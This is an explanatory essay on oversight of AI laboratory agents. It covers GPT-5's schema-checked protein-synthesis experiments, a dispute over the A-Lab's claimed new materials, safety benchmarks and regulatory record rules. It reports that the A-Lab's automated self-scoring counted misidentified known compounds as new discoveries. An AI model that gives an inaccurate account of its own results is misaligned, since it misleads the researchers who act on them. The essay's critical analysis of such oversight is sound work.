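A laboratory agent can make mistakes that no one can undo. If it pipettes the wrong liquid into the last of a patient's tumour sample, the sample is destroyed, whereas someone can usually correct a data-analysis agent's mistake by restoring the files and running the analysis again. A bad mixture can also damage an instrument or injure the person who opens the container. *LABSHIELD* (2026), which tests whether models can plan laboratory work safely, describes laboratory hazards as frequent, often hard to see (clear glassware, for example) and typically irreversible in their consequences.

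Some tests that work for research agents on a computer are also impossible in a laboratory. Ning and colleagues could continue two copies of an agent from the same saved point, but nobody can save the state of a reaction. A laboratory can repeat an experiment only with new material on another day, so it must run comparisons side by side. Trials also cost more, which makes it harder to collect the thousands of error-free runs that the 3/*p* rule requires for rare failures.

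### Proposing, ordering, operating and releasing

The powers Ahn lists include buying reagents, running experiments, and releasing results without review. Ahn asks for approval before execution, validated protocols, limits on access to reagents, and a record of who or what handled each sample. These requirements might apply to proposing, ordering, operating and releasing roughly as follows.

| What the agent may do | What can go wrong | Checks due |
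|---|---|---|
| Propose an experiment | The design is useless or dangerous | Automatic limits on the design, and a specialist's review of any new kind of experiment |
| Order reagents | It buys something unsuitable or restricted | A list of approved items, a spending limit, and a person's approval for anything else |
| Operate equipment | It ruins samples, breaks instruments or hurts someone | A validated protocol, limits built into the hardware, and a rehearsal with water or dye |
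| Release results | Other people act on a false finding | The raw data, a second kind of measurement, and a named person who signs |

Ordering materials is worth treating separately from operating robots, because an agent that can use only what is in stock has a much smaller action space than one that can also buy chemicals. Releasing results moves no materials, but a false result can cause far more waste in other laboratories than one ruined plate.

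### A closed loop with GPT-5

Coscientist, which Boiko and colleagues described in Nature in 2023, was the precedent for letting a language model run experiments. It used GPT-4 to plan chemical reactions, read instrument documentation and write code for laboratory robots, though people still moved plates between instruments.

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave GPT-5 less freedom on a much larger project. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes DNA with salts, sugars, other ingredients and an extract of broken-up bacteria, which contains the machinery that builds the protein. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much a mixture has made.

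GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures in four copies, along with controls and known amounts of the protein for comparison. A well held 20 microlitres, of which 2 were a standard buffer, 2 were DNA and 5 were bacterial extract. GPT-5 decided how to fill the remaining 11 microlitres.

Before the robots ran a design, a program checked it against a fixed schema, which set out what a plate had to contain, including the layout, the controls, the number of copies, and which reagents were available in what volumes. Because some designs failed this check, the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed. Other software then turned each accepted design into robot instructions, using protocols that Ginkgo's staff had written. After the run, GPT-5 received the measurements and designed the next round.

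| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | GPT-5 had no earlier results |
| 1 | 32 | Results from round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | Some extra reagents that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | Web access, a computer, a rival group's paper and fuller data; better DNA and extract |
| 4 | 62 | Much the same approach as round 3 |
| 5 | 128 | Selection of designs by grading GPT-5's reasoning |

The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, set by a group led by Michael Jewett. The yield rose by 27%.

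The scale is a little smaller than the headline figures suggest. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) mentions 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. Smith and colleagues attribute 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures to GPT-5's designs, but their counts for the six rounds add up to 28,008. All of these researchers worked for OpenAI or Ginkgo, which paid for the project, so an outside replication would be valuable.

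### What the schema let through

After the robots finished, the team found that two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 had tried to reduce the standard buffer to make room for other ingredients. The robots presumably added the usual buffer anyway, and the wells were too full. The team then changed the schema to block such reductions. In the other plate, GPT-5's code divided by a million to convert nanolitres to microlitres, when it should have divided by a thousand. Every well on that plate contained only glucose and ribose, and none made protein.

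The schema accepted the sugar plate because the robots could carry out the design. A program can easily check that a volume is within limits, but it can catch an experiment that makes no sense only if someone anticipated that kind of nonsense. A rule that every mixture must contain the building blocks of DNA and RNA would have stopped this plate, but it might also have blocked a useful experiment that tested leaving some of them out.

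Two in 480 is about 0.4%, and the true rate of flaws this obvious could be as high as 1.3%. Both flaws were easy to notice afterwards, but the count probably misses subtler mistakes. An error that left a mixture with 10% too little magnesium, for example, would have looked like a mediocre recipe. The count also covers only designs that had already passed the schema.

Other problems arose in the laboratory, and no check of the design could have caught them. In early plates, the yields of identical mixtures often varied by more than 40% of their average. Staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could pipette more accurately and solids wouldn't form, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. When the laboratory was busy, some plates sat in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Until round 3, GPT-5 received only the yields, which couldn't show whether the recipe or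 the run was at fault. From then on, it also received the reagents' batch numbers, pipetting errors and actual incubation times.

The project also produced a little evidence about judging an agent's process. In rounds 0 to 2, another language model played a senior scientist and scored GPT-5's designs and its reasons for them. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs kept falling in rounds 3 and 4, after the scoring stopped. Smith and colleagues reached no firm conclusion about whether the scores helped. A laboratory shouldn't assume that a well-argued proposal will work better than a poorly argued one, though it may still want the argument to spot hazards.

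### How much people contributed

*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people at the two companies chose the problem and set the limits. Ginkgo's staff made the extract, prepared and loaded reagents, and monitored the robots. The $422 figure came from tests they ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes.

The published costs allow a rough estimate of how much of the saving came from ingredients that GPT-5 controlled. The cost per gram is

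cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre.

The old recipe cost $1,676 a litre and yielded 2.4 grams, or $698 a gram. The new one yielded 3.04 grams at $422 a gram, so it must have cost about $1,283 a litre, or $393 less. Only about $65 of that saving came from the salts, sugars and other reagents. The other $328 came from using less extract and DNA, and the project's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both. If spending on extract and DNA had stayed the same, the new recipe would have cost about $530 a gram at its higher yield, 24% less than the old one.

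Even the 24% can't all be credited to GPT-5, because the better extract and DNA probably raised the yield. The biggest improvement came in round 3, when the team changed both and also gave GPT-5 web access and Jewett's paper. Buntz reports that Jewett told Nature the resulting recipe was "broadly similar" to his own. However, GPT-5 had suggested one of the key substitutions in that recipe before it saw the paper. The comparison with the old recipe uses its published figures. Running the old and new recipes side by side with the same extract and DNA would show how much the recipe itself contributes.

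The result also depends on the container. In the small wells that the robots use, the winning mixture yielded only 0.29 grams a litre, at a cost of about $4,400 a gram. Another of GPT-5's mixtures yielded 0.72 grams a litre there. When the team tried a third mixture on 12 other proteins, only six reached yields high enough to see in a standard test. OpenAI lists the reliance on one protein and one production system among the project's limitations.

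These points limit the claim but don't suggest that the agent was unsafe. The schema restricted GPT-5 to a list of ordinary reagents and a harmless protein, so its worst known errors wasted two plates. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's ability to improve laboratory protocols may have biosecurity implications. A schema that checks only whether robots can carry out a design would not address them.

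### The A-Lab's new materials

Measuring a glowing protein is fairly simple, but when a result is harder to interpret, a laboratory agent can score itself as successful and be wrong about what it has made.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab in Berkeley had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days. Machine-learning programs, rather than a general-purpose language model, chose recipes based on published ones. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and ground up the product. An X-ray instrument then measured the product's diffraction pattern, a series of peaks whose positions and heights depend on how the atoms are arranged.

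Software interpreted the pattern by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of a crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. The A-Lab therefore assessed its own product, moving on if the target made up more than half of it and trying another recipe if not.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined 36 samples that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that had needed human help. They found errors in 35 and concluded that none of the materials was new. In 18 samples, the model fitted the data very poorly. In eight, the crystal structure used for the fit was not the predicted one. Three were compounds already listed in a standard database. The most common problem, found in 24 samples, was that the predicted material differed from a known one only in having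 its atoms in a regular order, and the A-Lab team had no evidence of that order.

One of these samples was an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. In the predicted material, the two metals occupy separate, regular positions, which should produce extra peaks in the diffraction pattern. Those peaks were missing. In the known material the metals mix at random, and the spacing of the atoms varies almost in proportion to the amount of each metal. If *x* is the share of magnesium,

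spacing = *x* × 4.214 + (1 − *x*) × 4.172,

where the two numbers are the spacings in pure magnesium oxide and pure nickel oxide, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). The A-Lab's sample had a spacing of 4.203, which gives *x* ≈ 0.74, close to three-quarters. So the robots had made the right composition, but it was a mixture that chemists had studied for years.

For some other targets, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical X-ray diffraction patterns, so the technique can't be used to distinguish them. Several of these targets were relatives of the pigment Naples yellow.

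### What the correction settled

The A-Lab team replied in an *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026. They said they had used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The article's title now ends in "inorganic materials". They removed one target because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57. After refitting the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of these and classed four as inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis.

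Both sides use the number 36 but count different things. Leeman and colleagues counted samples the team had originally reported as more than half target material. The correction counts samples whose pattern can't be fitted satisfactorily without the target, even if the product contains a lot of other material. The corrected article, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, also counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success.

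The critics were right about novelty, and the team has withdrawn its claim that the materials were new to science. The A-Lab's figure of 36 out of 57 targets is somewhat encouraging for someone who wants a powder of a given composition and basic structure, but someone who needs the exact predicted crystal can't rely on it. The two sides still disagree about the quality of some of the fits, and more diffraction data of the same kind probably won't settle that.

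This is a serious problem for outcome scoring, but a log of the robots' actions wouldn't have solved it, because the identification would have been wrong even if the log showed that every powder was weighed and heated correctly. The critics needed the evidence behind the score. The team had published plots of the diffraction patterns and the structure files used to fit them. Leeman and colleagues traced the plots with software and recovered the measurements by adding the fitted curve to the plotted difference between fit and data. The recovered data were poorer than the originals but good enough to test whether known compounds explained the patterns better. The structure files showed the eight substitutions.

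Adding a second kind of measurement would help more than keeping a better record of the first. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls for future work of this kind to include independent measurements and to count attempted syntheses, reported candidates and confirmed materials separately. A laboratory that keeps the physical sample can make independent measurements later. In a more recent A-Lab project, *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), the laboratory stored the leftover powder from each sample in a labelled vial.

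People working by hand face the same difficulty with predicted materials. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes chemists' attempts to make 34 candidates from three large databases. Three formed the ordered structure and had not been reported before. The paper warns that a compound missing from the main database of crystal structures may still be in the literature. One material proposed by a generative model was an ordered version of a material chemists had made in 1971. An agent should therefore have to search the literature and fit both ordered and disordered structures before it announces a discovery.

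### Safety exams for models

Developers can test what a model knows about laboratory safety without giving it access to a lab. *LabSafety Bench* (2024) has 765 multiple-choice questions, based on US workplace safety rules, and 404 realistic scenarios containing hazards. Of the 19 models in its published comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o scored highest, but every model made mistakes. *LabSafety Bench* recommends human oversight for even the best models. Extra training on safety material helped smaller models considerably, but other, more advanced methods helped surprisingly little. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may well score higher.

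A high exam score would still be weak evidence that an agent can run a laboratory safely. GPT-5 would almost certainly answer correctly if asked how many nanolitres are in a microlitre, but its code got the conversion wrong and the robots filled a plate with sugar. Exam questions also describe the situation in words, whereas an agent at work has to notice that a lid is missing or a bottle is in the wrong place.

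*LABSHIELD* gets closer to real work by testing whether models recognise hazards from images as well as text and plan around them. A good plan can still fail when a gripper slips or a sensor gives a false reading, so the equipment needs its own tests. An operator could load a rack in the wrong order, using only water, and count how often the agent stops. The operator should also check that the equipment rejects any out-of-range command from the agent. The second test matters more because the equipment's limits still work when the agent doesn't recognise the danger.

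### What regulated laboratories already require

Companies that make or test medicines have long had to prove where their data came from. The US Food and Drug Administration expects records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate (ALCOA). Regulators also expect audit trails, which are automatic, time-stamped records of who created, changed or deleted an entry. A correction must leave the earlier value readable. These rules generally don't apply to early research like the A-Lab's, but they fit laboratory agents well.

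For an agent, an "attributable" record should identify the model and its version, the design it submitted, the person who approved the design, and the instrument that ran it. A contemporaneous record would show that a plate spent 30 hours in the incubator, even if the design specified 20. That entry should come from the incubator, since an agent can't reliably vouch for its own actions. An original record is the instrument's own data file, which Leeman and colleagues didn't have. Meeting the ALCOA requirements doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion, since the A-Lab could have met them all and still mistaken a known compound for a new one.

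The European Union has gone further by drafting rules for AI in medicines manufacturing. The European Commission published them for consultation in July 2025 as a draft of Annex 22 to its manufacturing guidelines. The draft had no legal force, and a final version may differ. It covers models used in applications that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Such a model would not be allowed to keep learning during use, and would always have to give the same output for the same input. Manufacturers would have to test it on independent data, and it would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces.

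Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They could use them in non-critical applications if a qualified person took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

The argument for this exclusion is that manufacturers can learn much more from testing a model that behaves the same way every time. But such a model can still be wrong. A fixed program with GPT-5's unit error would ruin every plate in the same way, and the manufacturer would find the error only if its tests included that conversion. The exclusion also applies equally to all critical uses, whether the model releases a batch by itself or proposes a setting that an independent instrument then checks.

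The draft would probably burden manufacturers less than it first appears. A company could let a language model search for a better recipe during early development, then have people validate the recipe and make every batch without the model. Regulators would then have to judge the recipe and the factory, but would not need to trust the model.
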